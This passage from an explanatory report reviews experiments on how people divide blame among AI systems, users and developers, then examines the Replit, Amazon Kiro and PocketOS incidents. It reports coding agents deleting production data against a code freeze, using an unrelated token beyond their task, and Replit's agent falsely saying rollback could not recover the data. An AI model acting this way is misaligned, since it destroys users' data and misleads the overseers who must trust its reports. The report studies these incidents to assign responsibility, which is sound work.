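In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown carried it out, which makes it possible to compare how people judge a human and an AI for the same act. Brown scored 93.9 when he decided to hack the bank, while the AI scored 73.7 when it made that decision. For only asking for money, Brown scored 49.7 and the AI 25.9. When the instruction was to hack the bank, Brown scored about 87 whether he gave the order or obeyed it.

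In each of these comparisons, the human received more blame than the AI for the same conduct. The evidence is weaker than it would be from a single experiment, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the people who read the swapped stories were on average seven years older. The swapped stories are also stranger, because participants had to imagine an AI that wanted money for its own political campaign.

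Similar comparisons in other settings have had mixed results, according to Carro and Lagnado's review of earlier work. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision about farming. Any gap was probably modest, since Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe what seems to be the same experiment as finding relatively similar blame for all three. In a 2015 experiment on moral dilemmas by Malle and co-authors, people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. In 2025, Qiao and co-authors found similar blame for humans and AI in a health setting. Two other studies from that year, one on driving and one on everyday tasks, found that people assigned more blame or responsibility to the AI system than to the human.

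The kind of wrong may explain some of this. Misjudging a complex junction is an error of skill, while deciding to rob a bank is a moral choice, and people may expect more moral understanding from a human than from a machine. No experiment described here varied only the kind of wrong. Database deletions by coding agents look more like errors of skill, so the bank robbery results may not apply to them.

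### What happens when the developer appears

Study 4 added the company that built the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could find ways to attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had not tested the system properly. Participants blamed the company heavily and about equally in both versions, with scores of 77.8 for ignoring the warning and 82.2 for failing to test, although they thought the company that ignored the warning could have foreseen much more.

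When the user had asked only for money, the developer's presence lowered the user's blame rating from 49.7 to 36.4. The AI's rating fell from 73.7 to 68.5, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human actor affects only how people judge the other humans. Their data do not quite establish this, because a statistical test found no difference between the user's 13-point drop and the AI's 5-point drop.

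The drop in the user's blame is still striking, because this version also gave people a new reason to blame him. He left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer had instructed him to supervise it. When he had ordered the hacking, people blamed him just as much whether or not the developer was mentioned. Mentioning a careless developer seems to reduce blame for a user who meant no harm, but not for one who planned the crime.

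Study 5 left out the developer and described the AI as a language model that planned the steps and a separate tool that carried them out. The user's conduct was the same, but his blame rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2. The model was rated 69.9 and the tool 79.3. This casts more doubt on the idea that only another human can reduce the user's blame. Naming more parties may draw attention away from the user even if all of them are software. An employer or a vendor could therefore affect how much people blame an engineer by explaining the system in more or less detail.

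Participants also did not treat blame as a fixed amount to share out. When the user had asked only for money, the ratings of the user and the AI totalled 123 if the story left out the developer, and the ratings of all three totalled 187 if it included the developer. Adding separate ratings is crude, but participants who could blame the developer clearly did not have to blame the others less by the same amount. This fits the view that responsibility is abundant better than the view that it disappears.

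### Whether blaming the AI helps the firm

Firms benefit from a scapegoat only if blaming the AI reduces the blame on them. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this by varying how human the AI seemed in stories based on real incidents, including a hospital's use of an algorithm to decide which staff got COVID-19 vaccines first. One version described the AI as a program, while another described it as a tall 30-year-old named Tay who had a dog and liked Star Wars.

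The results depended on how participants gave their answers. In Study 2, 163 people rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. The human-like description raised the AI's rating from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating rose from 5.6 to 6.0, which could be chance, but the scapegoat theory predicts a fall. In Study 3, 101 people had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties after an AI showed violent videos to a small child. The human-like description raised the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

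The second format partly creates the trade-off it measures, because when shares must add up to 100, a larger share for one party means a smaller share for another. The company did not have to be the one that lost, though, and in an earlier correlational study by Joo, people who saw more of a mind in the AI also gave the company a smaller share. But the drop in the company's share in Study 3 was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. The evidence that a human-like AI protects a firm is therefore weak, and Joo also advises caution.

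In Joo's studies, the AI's share of the blame was small even at its highest. Participants in the first study gave it about 8%, against 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company. Carro and Lagnado's participants, however, blamed the AI more than the user in the basic version of the bank story. The results may differ partly because the bank story stresses that the AI decided "autonomously", and most versions include no company to blame. If so, a public account that says an agent acted on its own, and leaves out who deployed it, should lead people to blame the machine more than a fuller account of the same event would.

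A firm might also gain from using a machine instead of a person. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) compared people who handed a task to an artificial agent with people who handed it to another person. After a bad outcome, others judged those who had used the machine more leniently and were more reluctant to punish them. Participants who delegated did not exploit this, but the paper warns that others might if they noticed it. A company that regularly handles complaints has more chance to notice it than a participant in one experiment.

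Joo cites a 2024 paper by Dong and Bocian, who found that people attribute moral responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. This matters because the first account of an incident often comes from someone involved in it. An engineer who writes that account may sincerely think the agent was responsible, while a stranger who reads it blames the engineer.

### Punishing the machine and making someone pay

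Blaming an AI leaves open who should be punished and who should pay. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) presented 3,315 Americans with harms caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. Participants rated how responsible the machine was, how much it deserved punishment and how aware it was of what it did. They then rated parties the law could hold liable, such as the machine's manufacturer. They also judged whether punishing the machine would reform it, deter others or give the victim retribution.

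People in the study wanted to punish AI systems, although existing law provides no way to do so. This supports the first half of Danaher's argument about a retribution gap, but it does not show that people would punish a human scapegoat instead.

Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and co-authors in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. This may be because developers have more money, but people may also expect them to pay because they profit from the product.

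### From invented cases to real ones

Participants in these experiments accept the account of events they are given. After a real incident, people argue over the facts, and the party best placed to know them may have a stake in the conclusion. Awad and Levine point out that people's reactions also depend on emotional details, opinion pieces and the views of community leaders. Franklin and colleagues think that news coverage and conversation will magnify small differences, because people tend to adopt the majority view around them. They did not test this, and a thorough investigation could instead reverse a first reaction, as the Air France 447 case shows.

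Most of the samples came from the online platforms Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and nearly all the participants lived in the United States or Britain. Awad and Levine found a much smaller gap in a representative sample, which is a reason to distrust the exact size of every effect found online. Carro and Lagnado's figures may be similarly inflated, and their first study had only 50 participants.

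A larger gap is that none of these experiments varied what an employer had ordered. Henry Brown is a private customer who chose to use the AI. His position differs from that of an engineer whose employer told them to use an agent and gave it the password to a live database. Joo's Study 3 comes closest, because it included a team at the company that made the final decisions together with the algorithm. When the AI had no human features, participants gave this team 31% of the responsibility and the company 29%, rather than singling out the employees or holding the company answerable for everything its employees did.

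These ratings are hard to use for predicting the outcome of a lawsuit because participants rated each party on a separate scale. A participant can give a user 50, an AI 74 and a developer 82 without deciding how much of the blame each should bear. A jury that divides legal fault has to decide each party's share, and it cannot assign any to the AI.

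## Mock-jury experiments on dividing legal fault

In a mock-jury experiment, participants judge a case as jurors would, often by dividing 100% of the fault among the parties. Most vignette experiments instead ask for a separate rating for each party. Suppose a participant in the dental case rates the engineer's blame at 80 out of 100 and the employer's at 90. Converted to shares, these ratings become 47% and 53%. A more lenient participant who gives ratings of 40 and 45 would produce the same shares. Shares therefore show which party is judged more at fault, but not whether total blame falls when a machine acts on its own, as the responsibility gap theory predicts. They also depend on which parties are listed.

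Votruba (2020), in *Dividing Responsibility*, gave 210 Americans a short case about a speeding driver who hits a bus that has run out of fuel and partly blocks a wet, foggy road. Those who considered the driver negligent assigned him 63% of the responsibility on average, the bus 17%, the road and weather 15%, and luck and other factors the rest. Courts cannot hold the weather liable, so a jury that could not choose it would have to assign its share elsewhere. Participants disagreed widely about the driver. About a quarter gave him less than half of the responsibility, and 16% gave him exactly half. They preferred multiples of ten, which matters because in many US states victims receive no compensation if their own share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

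### The human who takes over

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied cases in which a machine hands a task to a person and something then goes wrong. Avery defines "fumble bias" as the tendency to put most of the fault on the person who takes over, even when that person is badly placed to act.

In the car studies, participants read 16 reports of crashes after a car's AI told the driver to take over. In the bail studies, a judge followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 when $5,000 was more usual. The defendant could not pay and spent a long time in jail, the charges did not lead to a conviction, and auditors suspected racial bias. Participants rated fault on a single scale from 0 (the human who took over was definitely at fault) to 100 (the other party was definitely at fault), with 50 meaning that both were equally at fault.

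| Human who takes over | Other party | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | The car's AI | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver | The AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver | The company that created the AI | 30 | 15.4 |
| Judge | An AI adviser | 65 | 37.6 |
| Judge | A human adviser | 65 | 46.8 |
| Judge | An AI adviser (repeat of the study) | 40 | 38.3 |
| Judge | An AI adviser, with an explanation of why handoffs fail | 40 | 49.4 |

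The car results are less dramatic than they look, because not all of the drivers were in a poor position to prevent the crash. One had been driving for an hour when he hit another vehicle while changing lanes, so an average score of 7.7 seems reasonable. A fairer test is the report in which the AI had driven for hours, heavy rain blocked its cameras, and the car crashed moments after the handover. The score was 27 against the AI, 36 against the developers and 33 against the company. Participants made some allowance for the circumstances but still put most of the fault on the driver.

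The bail studies are better evidence because the judge did the same thing in both versions. With a human adviser, the score was too close to 50 to show that participants put more fault on either the judge or the adviser, but with an AI adviser, they put more of the fault on the judge. Avery attributes this to people looking for someone capable of moral judgement, and participants did rate the AI's moral capacity far below that of either human. However, ten extra points of moral capacity were associated with only about one extra point of fault, so moral capacity can explain only a small part of the difference.

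A professional may still be safer following the machine than overruling it. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose. They viewed the doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice, even when the treatment harmed the patient.

In the last bail study, Avery told half of the participants that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and that hardly any judge could have caught this mistake. The bias against the judge disappeared. The Path Model predicts this result because the explanation made the judge seem less able to prevent the harm. However, the explanation came close to giving participants the answer, and in court the other side could challenge an expert who made the same claims.

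### Taking the AI off the list

Real verdict forms do not list the AI, so verdicts cannot show whether jurors would have liked to blame it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 sets of answers, or "records":

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice with an AI tool and other software. A scammer uses one of the recordings to trick her husband into paying $100,000.
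- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition ignores the warning on an AI-written diet plan, follows a friend's suggestion to fast as well, and ends up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers.
- **Data loss.** An AI system that is supposed to fix a restaurant's slow website deletes a neighbour's business records.

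The parties were always the victim, the user, the AI, and the company that had developed and deployed it. None of the users was acting on an employer's orders.

Participants first had to learn a simplified legal definition of fault. A party was at fault only if it had not taken reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and the harm was foreseeable. In Phase 1 they divided the fault among all four parties. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so in Phase 2 they divided the fault among the other three. In Phase 3 they divided it among those three again after learning how the law uses fault to determine payments.

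In Phase 1, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. Participants assigned it fault in 40% of the records for the manuscript case, 37% for the data loss, 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. The researchers had written the kidnapping and diet cases so that the deployer's product had not clearly caused the harm. Participants therefore blamed the AI mainly where it had contributed to the harm. Their tendency to see a mind in the AI systems they use every day was almost unrelated to how much they blamed the AI.

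Some participants treated the AI as separate from the company that deployed it. One gave the agent in the data-loss case 65% of the fault for deleting records without checking with anyone, and did not blame the deployer separately. Another gave the agent 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it to.

### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues define "blame leakage" as the part of the AI's fault that moves to the user or the victim when the AI is removed from the list of parties jurors can assign fault to. They measure it in two ways.

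The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share. Leakage is then the combined increase in the user's and the victim's shares between Phase 1 and Phase 2. The proportional measure assumes that each remaining party's share should grow by the same factor, so that the shares add up to 100 again. If the AI's share was *a*, that factor is 100/(100 − *a*), and only growth beyond that factor counts as leakage.

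The participant labelled P033 gave the AI 15% of the fault in the manuscript case, so the factor was 100/85, or about 1.18:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P033's Phase 1 answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Expected under the absolute measure | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Expected under the proportional measure | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| P033's Phase 2 answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |
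| Absolute leakage | +15 | –25 | +10 | – |
| Proportional leakage | +13.2 | –17.1 | +3.8 | – |

By the absolute measure, 25 points leaked, more than the AI's original 15, because P033 also took 10 points from the deployer. If the loss is $100,000, each defendant pays only its own share, and the user has no money, the author receives $30,000 under P033's second answer. The author would have received $55,000 if the deployer had absorbed the AI's share.

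By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 (73%) of the 97 records that had blamed the AI. It went only to the victim in 23 of them, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 records (27%). This measure leaves out two records in which the AI had all of the fault, because no one else had a share to scale up.

The 73% measures how often participants departed from the rule that a deployer answers for its AI, as an employer answers for an employee. A participant who scaled up the other shares in proportion counts as a case of leakage, although their view of the three parties had not changed. The 27% is better evidence that removing the AI turned people against the user or the victim. Even that figure may be too high, because the experiment had no control group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Some people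 change their minds when they reconsider a case, and removing the AI does not by itself explain why P033 also reduced the deployer's share.

In most records, jurors assigned the AI no fault, so leakage could not occur. Across all 389 usable records, it occurred in 18% by the absolute measure and 7% by the proportional one. Leakage would therefore affect a minority of jurors' verdicts, but it could be costly for the victims in those cases.

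### The data-loss case and the liability thresholds

The data-loss case resembles the deletion at the dental clinic. Two neighbours, one with an electronics store and the other with a restaurant, share a server. The store owner manages it, does not label the files, and ignores two emails recommending a free backup. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the other business. The AI finds the disk full, assumes order data more than a week old no longer matters, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to the store, which loses $100,000.

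When participants could not assign fault to the AI, they gave the victim 41% of the fault on average and the deployer and user 59% together. The victim's share is high partly because of how the researchers wrote the case. The store owner had promised to manage the server and could easily have made a backup. The deployer could have built in a confirmation step and the user could have mentioned the other data, but the case said neither had a duty to protect that data.

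The Path Model's two conditions for blame are a duty and the ability to prevent the harm. Across all four cases, the party that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, against 58% by chance. Parties with identical answers to the model's questions received similar shares of fault in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% by chance. The model is therefore much better at predicting which party gets more fault than how much each gets.

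In Phase 3, the researchers tested whether participants would adjust their findings to change who got paid. One group learned only rules under which payments rise gradually with fault. The others each learned a rule with a threshold. Under one such rule, a victim with any fault got nothing, and under another, a victim got nothing if they were at least 50% at fault. A third rule let the victim collect everything they were owed from a deployer with any fault, and a fourth allowed this only if the deployer was at least 51% at fault. An on-screen calculator showed the effect of each answer.

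Participants crossed a threshold in only 10 of 258 records (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group without one. None of the four rules had a clear effect alone. When the researchers combined them, answers were on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

Some of the crossings look deliberate. In the data-loss case, one participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons. That change raised the victim's compensation from nothing to $51,000. Another participant raised the deployer's share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51% by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, which was not in the case description. None of the participants who explained a crossing mentioned the money.

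Real jurors may respond more strongly than the participants did. Participants saw their earlier answers, which probably encouraged them to stay consistent, and many had started too far from a threshold for a small change to matter. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault where doing so would bar all compensation. But that study compared different places, so other differences between them could explain the result.

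### Why some experiments find more blame for the AI

In Carro and Lagnado's story about an AI that hacks a bank to make money, participants blamed the AI more than its user. In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, nearly two thirds of participants gave the AI no fault. The question format may explain part of this difference, since separate ratings let people blame the AI heavily without blaming anyone else less, whereas the mock jurors had to divide 100% of the fault. But a mock juror who wanted to blame the AI a little could have given it 1%, so the fixed total does not explain so many zeros. The format also does not always change the direction of a result. *Human and machine drivers* reports that people in China and South Korea held human drivers less responsible as automation increased, whether they rated responsibility or divided it.

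Legal instruction is a more likely reason for the zeros. A standard of reasonable care is hard to apply to software, although some participants tried. Legal vocabulary alone seems to matter little. When Avery asked 35 people about fault, blame, legal liability and four similar concepts after a car crash, the average scores were all between 23 and 29, with no clear differences. But those participants did not first have to pass a test on the legal definition of fault. Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, designed a larger experiment in which 4,200 South Koreans judged traffic accidents in legal terms. In March 2026 they added 2,000 participants, who judged the same accidents in everyday language. If the two groups divided responsibility differently, legal framing is probably part of the explanation.

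The choice of parties that participants can blame also matters. Most versions of the bank story include no company, whereas Nguyen and colleagues always included the deployer. Participants who saw the AI as a product could therefore blame the business behind it. One participant wrote that they had given the AI's share to its maker because a machine cannot be held accountable. In Avery's car studies, replacing the AI with the company made little difference, but participants never saw both on the same scale.

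The facts of the cases also differ, which could matter just as much. Avery's drivers were at the wheel when they crashed, while the user in the bank story had only asked for money and the AI chose to commit the crime.

Rachlinski and a co-author presented accidents to 967 trial judges, who assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one in identical circumstances and treated the injuries it caused as more serious. Avery predicts that technology companies may have an advantage in the first court cases about failed handovers. The judges' answers suggest that this advantage depends on having a human to share the fault, as Tesla had in the Benavides case, where the jury put two thirds of the fault on the driver.

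### What mock juries lack

Participants in these experiments answer alone, while jurors must reach a joint verdict. Votruba's results suggest that jurors may disagree widely at first, even about a simple crash. Discussion could average out their differences, but Avery notes that groups sometimes move towards more extreme positions, which would strengthen fumble bias. Research on deliberation has produced inconsistent results.

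Mock jurors also hear no lawyers or witnesses. They read a summary of a few sentences, which leaves out most of what could change a juror's mind about a company. In the data-loss case, they read as fact that the company could easily have added a confirmation step. A real company would dispute this, and the store owner's lawyer would look for internal documents about earlier deletions. The Benavides trial included a dispute over data that Tesla had failed to hand over.

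The participants in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues were also more selected than a jury. They had to have a degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. They also began by writing down a percentage for the AI, which real jurors do not do, so jurors may never think of the AI's conduct as a separate share that someone else has to absorb.

Predictions about juries can affect cases that never go to trial. Avery points out that if defence lawyers and insurers expect the average juror to blame the human driver, they will adjust their settlement offers.

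## Coding agents that deleted data or caused outages

After a coding agent deletes real data, the facts usually come from the parties in dispute, whereas mock jurors are given an agreed set of facts. Three cases have enough of a public record to compare the parties' accounts: a deletion on the coding platform Replit in July 2025, an outage at Amazon that December, and a deletion at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026.

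### Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's AI agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post, quotes a Fast Company report that he built the app entirely on Replit, which also hosted its database of business contacts. Lemkin then declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but the agent deleted the database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

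On 18 July, Lemkin wrote on X that Replit had gone rogue and deleted everything (post reproduced in SFist, 2025). He accepted that every tool has flaws, but asked how anyone could use this one for a live product if it ignored all orders. He complained mainly about the product and the company selling it.

When the user questioned Replit's agent, it replied that it had panicked, had run commands without permission and was responsible for a "catastrophic failure". It also said that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data, but rollback did restore it, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026).

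Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that Replit's agent had deleted data from the production database, the live one that an app's users depend on, and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He did not dispute Lemkin's account, and he offered a refund. That weekend, Replit started work on automatically separating development databases from live ones. Masad also promised a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any.

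Some commentators put more of the responsibility on Lemkin. The Stack wrote that he "wailed" on X, and quoted a description of Replit's rollback function as covering database changes. Fast Company wrote that "vibe coders", people who build software by describing what they want to an AI, might overestimate what agents can do. Lemkin came to partly share this view. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that if he had understood this better he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

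Masad's acceptance of blame fits what is known about how much Replit controlled. Replit supplied the agent, hosted the database and decided whether the agent could access it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and Replit seems to have had no setting that would enforce it. A more experienced developer might have kept test data separate from live data, but Replit could do this for every customer at once.

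### Amazon's Kiro

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers their spending, failed for 13 hours in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China. AI's involvement became public in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

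According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The employee said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". That criticism extends beyond the agent to people at Amazon, since someone there should have anticipated a foreseeable outage.

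Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error" and said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Its statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* said the staff member had "broader permissions than expected". In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon stressed that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* quotes The Verge as saying that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that this time Kiro had its operator's permissions.

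Amazon then published a correction on its own website, attributing the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of access rights). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and said that no customer had inquired about the interruption. It also called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was only about where it happened.

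In its correction, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. The two sides disagree mainly about which condition to call the cause. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without the broad permissions, and the permissions would have done no harm that day without Kiro's choice, so both were causes by Porter and colleagues' test. Amazon's comparison with other tools holds for the permissions but leaves out the choice. An engineer with the same access would still have had to decide that deleting a live environment was a good way to repair it.

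"User error" also doesn't specify which user was at fault, since the person who ran Kiro may not have set the permissions. After the outage, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production systems, which suggests that its own procedures had lacked a check.

Amazon developed the agent, deployed it and employed the engineer, so if a customer had claimed compensation, whether the engineer or the agent was at fault would probably have made little difference. The question mattered much more for sales. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells these tools to AWS customers, who would worry more about an agent that deletes live systems than about an employee's access rights. Amazon may sincerely believe its explanation, but it was also the one least damaging to the product.

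### The line missing from Amazon's briefing note

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week. One left customers unable to complete purchases for nearly six hours. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional.

A briefing note for an Amazon engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Its list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times had seen both versions.

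Amazon published another correction, writing that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, although the Financial Times had reported that Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

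The correction doesn't mention the missing line. Somebody may have removed it because they checked the incidents and found that only one involved AI, which would make the original wording misleading. Or they may have wanted to keep an embarrassing admission out of a document that many people would read. Nobody outside Amazon can tell which explanation is right without knowing who made the edit and why.

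Amazon wrote that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. Amazon accepted more organisational blame here than in its February correction. But calling the cause unrelated to AI is odd, because the engineer was acting on an AI tool's advice. Avery's mock jurors made a similar judgement to Amazon's when they assigned more fault to a judge who had followed an AI's recommendation than to the AI.

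Several Amazon engineers instead blamed job cuts, telling the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units handling more urgent incidents each day. Amazon, which had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, disputes this. If the engineers are right, senior management deserves much of the blame, and a public argument over whether to blame the AI or its user leaves that out.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described the events the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

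1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
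4. The token also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup that Jer Crane, the founder, could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

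Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and that a member of its team had acknowledged a bug in one of its restrictions after an earlier incident. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were part of its design. Railway deleted volumes without confirmation, kept backups on the volume they were supposed to protect, and issued tokens that could do almost anything. He also complained that, the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform. He left the model's responsibility for a later article.

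Crane anticipated the reply that PocketOS was itself to blame. He answered that it was paying for the best model available and had written explicit safety rules for the agent, as the vendors advised. But he also argued that such rules are only advisory and that limits have to be built into the systems around the model. By that reasoning, PocketOS should not have relied on its written rules while the agent could read a file containing a powerful token.

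He says in his defence that nobody at PocketOS knew how powerful the token was, because Railway gave no warning when they created it. This is a good answer about the token but a less convincing one about the backups, since wiping a volume deletes them, according to the Railway documentation he quotes.

### How the vendors and the public replied

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied on X that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The company later recovered all the data and published its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The title blames the AI and implies that the customer is responsible for it, but the text also describes a gap in Railway's own safeguards. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour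 delay to the API.

Abdelwahab contradicts Crane about the tokens. Railway did offer narrower ones, limited to a single workspace or project, but PocketOS's token had the broadest access possible. Abdelwahab admits that Railway had not made the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required. Crane's complaint is still partly right, because the narrower tokens did not limit what a program could do within its workspace or project. Abdelwahab also blames the agent for misinterpreting its task, and recommends Railway's own tools for agents as a safer alternative.

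According to Tom's Hardware, Railway appeared to admit some fault, and both companies were working to prevent a repeat. Cursor and Anthropic seem not to have published comparable accounts, so little is known about how they would divide the responsibility.

Many people online blamed Crane. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) described the reaction for French readers. One commenter on Hacker News called the criticism of Railway fair but said that PocketOS should have known better, and that a human could have made the same mistake. Another asked whether people really check every operation that a new key allows. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to production. If Crane's account is right, nobody made that decision, and PocketOS was instead careless in leaving a key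 where the agent could find it.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) analyses the incident as an insurer might and concludes that the decisive problem was that no enforceable boundary kept the agent from destroying data. This explains the loss better than "the agent went rogue" does, but it doesn't settle who was to blame, because PocketOS could have created such a boundary by storing the token elsewhere, and Railway could have done so by delaying the deletion.

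### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had verified nothing, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane called this a confession and presented it as proof that Cursor's safety rules had failed.

Similar messages appeared in later incidents. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 confused a production database with a test one and reported that it was to blame, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). In September Claude Code told a developer, "I broke something", after deleting 48,218 of his working files, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026).

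Anyone with the logs can check the parts of an agent's confession that cover which command it ran, which files it had opened and whether its instructions prohibited deletions. In the PocketOS case, Crane confirmed that the rules the agent quoted were consistent with Cursor's documentation and his company's project rules. Claims about motives, such as that the agent "guessed" or "panicked", are much harder to check.

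An agent's explanation of why it deleted data is weak evidence of the actual cause. Developers train language models to produce fluent, helpful text, but don't train them to report accurately on their own computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, explains that a model's account of its reasoning may just reflect how people usually explain theirs. People who have made a serious mistake at work often say that they panicked, so a model can produce the same explanation whether or not anything like panic affected its choice.

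The wording of the question matters too, because a customer who asks "why did you do it?" has already assumed that the agent is the culprit. Lemkin went further and had the agent write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff, according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also rated the severity of its own behaviour at 95 out of 100. AI Weirdness showed that such an apology can mean little: ChatGPT apologised for advising it to hire a giraffe as chief executive, although ChatGPT had never given that advice.

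Models also rarely blame anything but themselves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could recognise a teenager's writing, then revealed the right answer and asked them to explain their mistakes. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that best described its bias was also the most affected by it. Guessing an author's age is very different from running a database, but if models accept blame almost every time, their acceptance is very weak evidence of who was at fault.

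Some evidence suggests that models can report on their own internal states. In a 2025 experiment, Lindsey inserted a known concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, according to *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026). Newer models may do better. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that a model's descriptions of its own behaviour became much more accurate late in training, although the researchers had not trained it to give them. The paper also proposed a test for whether such descriptions share a cause with the behaviour. Nobody appears to have applied a test like this to an agent that had just deleted a database.

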